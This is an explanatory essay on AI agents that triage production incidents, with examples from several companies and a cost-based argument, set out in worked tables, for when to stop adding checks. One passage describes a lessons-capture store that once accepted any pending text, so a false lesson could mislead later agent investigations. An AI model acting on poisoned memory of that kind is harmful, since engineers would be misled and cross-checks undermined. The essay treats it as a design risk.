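Teams that use AI to diagnose live systems end the chain of checkers much earlier than the philosophy might suggest. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for Kiro, Amazon's AI coding service. One Sunday at 2:33 a.m., an alarm reported that a model's responses were stalling. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, and the engineer on call replied with one sentence saying what to do.

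The diagnosis was that responses were stalling because of either a bug or a capacity problem, and it came with a recommended next step. That was precise enough for the engineer to decide what to do, and further checking of the exact mechanism could wait.

Every claim the agent posts links to the query that produced it, so the engineer can look up the evidence. When a judgement is ambiguous, the agent asks models from three providers and gathers more evidence if they disagree. To limit the harm a wrong diagnosis can do, the team gives the agent read-only access to its cloud accounts. Of the agent's actions, 96.9% only read information.

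Engineers' corrections go into every later session so that the agent doesn't repeat an error. Somarouthu admits that the system for capturing these lessons once accepted whatever text was pending. A false lesson stored this way could mislead every later investigation, including those by agents that are supposed to check one another.

Claude is the first responder for failed builds at Anthropic, and it posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. One evening, an engineer asked it why about 44 tests had stopped running. Claude blamed a feature flag (a switch that turns part of a program on or off) that someone had turned on that morning, and said that turning it off would be safe. A colleague turned it off, and three minutes later Claude reported that the error rate was back to normal.

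Nobody asked for a second diagnosis. The flag took moments to switch, the result was visible within minutes, and a mistake would have been just as easy to undo. Claude both proposed the cause and checked the result. That would be a poor arrangement for a subtle question, but anyone on the team could look up the error rate. For changes to code, Claude proposes a fix and the engineer on call reviews, merges and deploys it.

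Other companies differ on whether a person must approve an agent's fix. At LegalZoom, which sells legal services online, an agent traces errors in customers' records and drafts a correction, but a support engineer must press "Approve" or "Reject", according to LegalZoom's *Earning the Right to Act*. Microsoft's agent for running cloud services can act without approval, and Azure SRE Agent's *Run modes* lists this as the default for responding to incidents. Its example is restarting a slow test version of an application, which is easier to recover from than a wrong change to a customer's legal record.

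### Stopping rules

These practices suggest that checking should stop when another check would cost more than the harm it is likely to prevent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent's diagnosis is wrong, and another check would take $400 of an engineer's time, catch 80% of wrong diagnoses and accept every correct one. The check would have an 8% chance of catching an error, so it would be worth doing if acting on a wrong diagnosis would cost more than $5,000.

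If the engineer only plans to roll back change 137, a wrong diagnosis would waste about $200 of work. The check would save $16 on average (0.10 × 0.80 × $200), so it isn't worth doing. If the engineer plans to delete customer records that the agent diagnosed as corrupt, a mistake might cost $100,000.

| Check before deleting records | Chance the diagnosis is wrong beforehand | Average saving | Worth $400? |
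|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | $8,000 | Yes |
| Second | 2.2% | $1,739 | Yes |
| Third | 0.44% | $354 | No |

The chain stops after two checks, even though nobody has shown that the second checker is perfect. This assumes that the second check catches 80% of what the first one missed. If the two checks share most of their errors and the second catches only 10%, it saves about $217, which is less than its $400 cost. The engineer should then spend the money on a different kind of check, such as an experiment. The 80% figure also has to be estimated, and the obvious way is to plant faults.

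How much harm a mistake does also depends on how soon people notice it. If the engineer rolls back the wrong change, the timeouts will continue and the team will know within a day. If a fix gives some customers the wrong price, it may be easy to undo, but the shop could lose money for months before anyone notices. An action counts as reversible here only if the team can undo it and can tell when it needs to be undone.

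| Planned action | If the diagnosis is wrong | A reasonable place to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Read more logs | Some time is lost | Before any check |
| Roll back change 137 | The timeouts continue | After comparing timestamps, with a count of timeouts afterwards |
| Ship the one-line fix | Other orders may fail | After an experiment on the change and tests that the agent hasn't seen |
| Delete customer records | The records are gone | After an experiment and approval by someone who knows what the records should contain |

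Sometimes the team can change the action instead of adding a checker. If the engineer copies the records before deleting them, and restoring them would cost $1,000, the first check saves only $80 on average. The copy reduces the expected loss more than either checker could, but somebody should try restoring a few records from it before the engineer deletes the originals.
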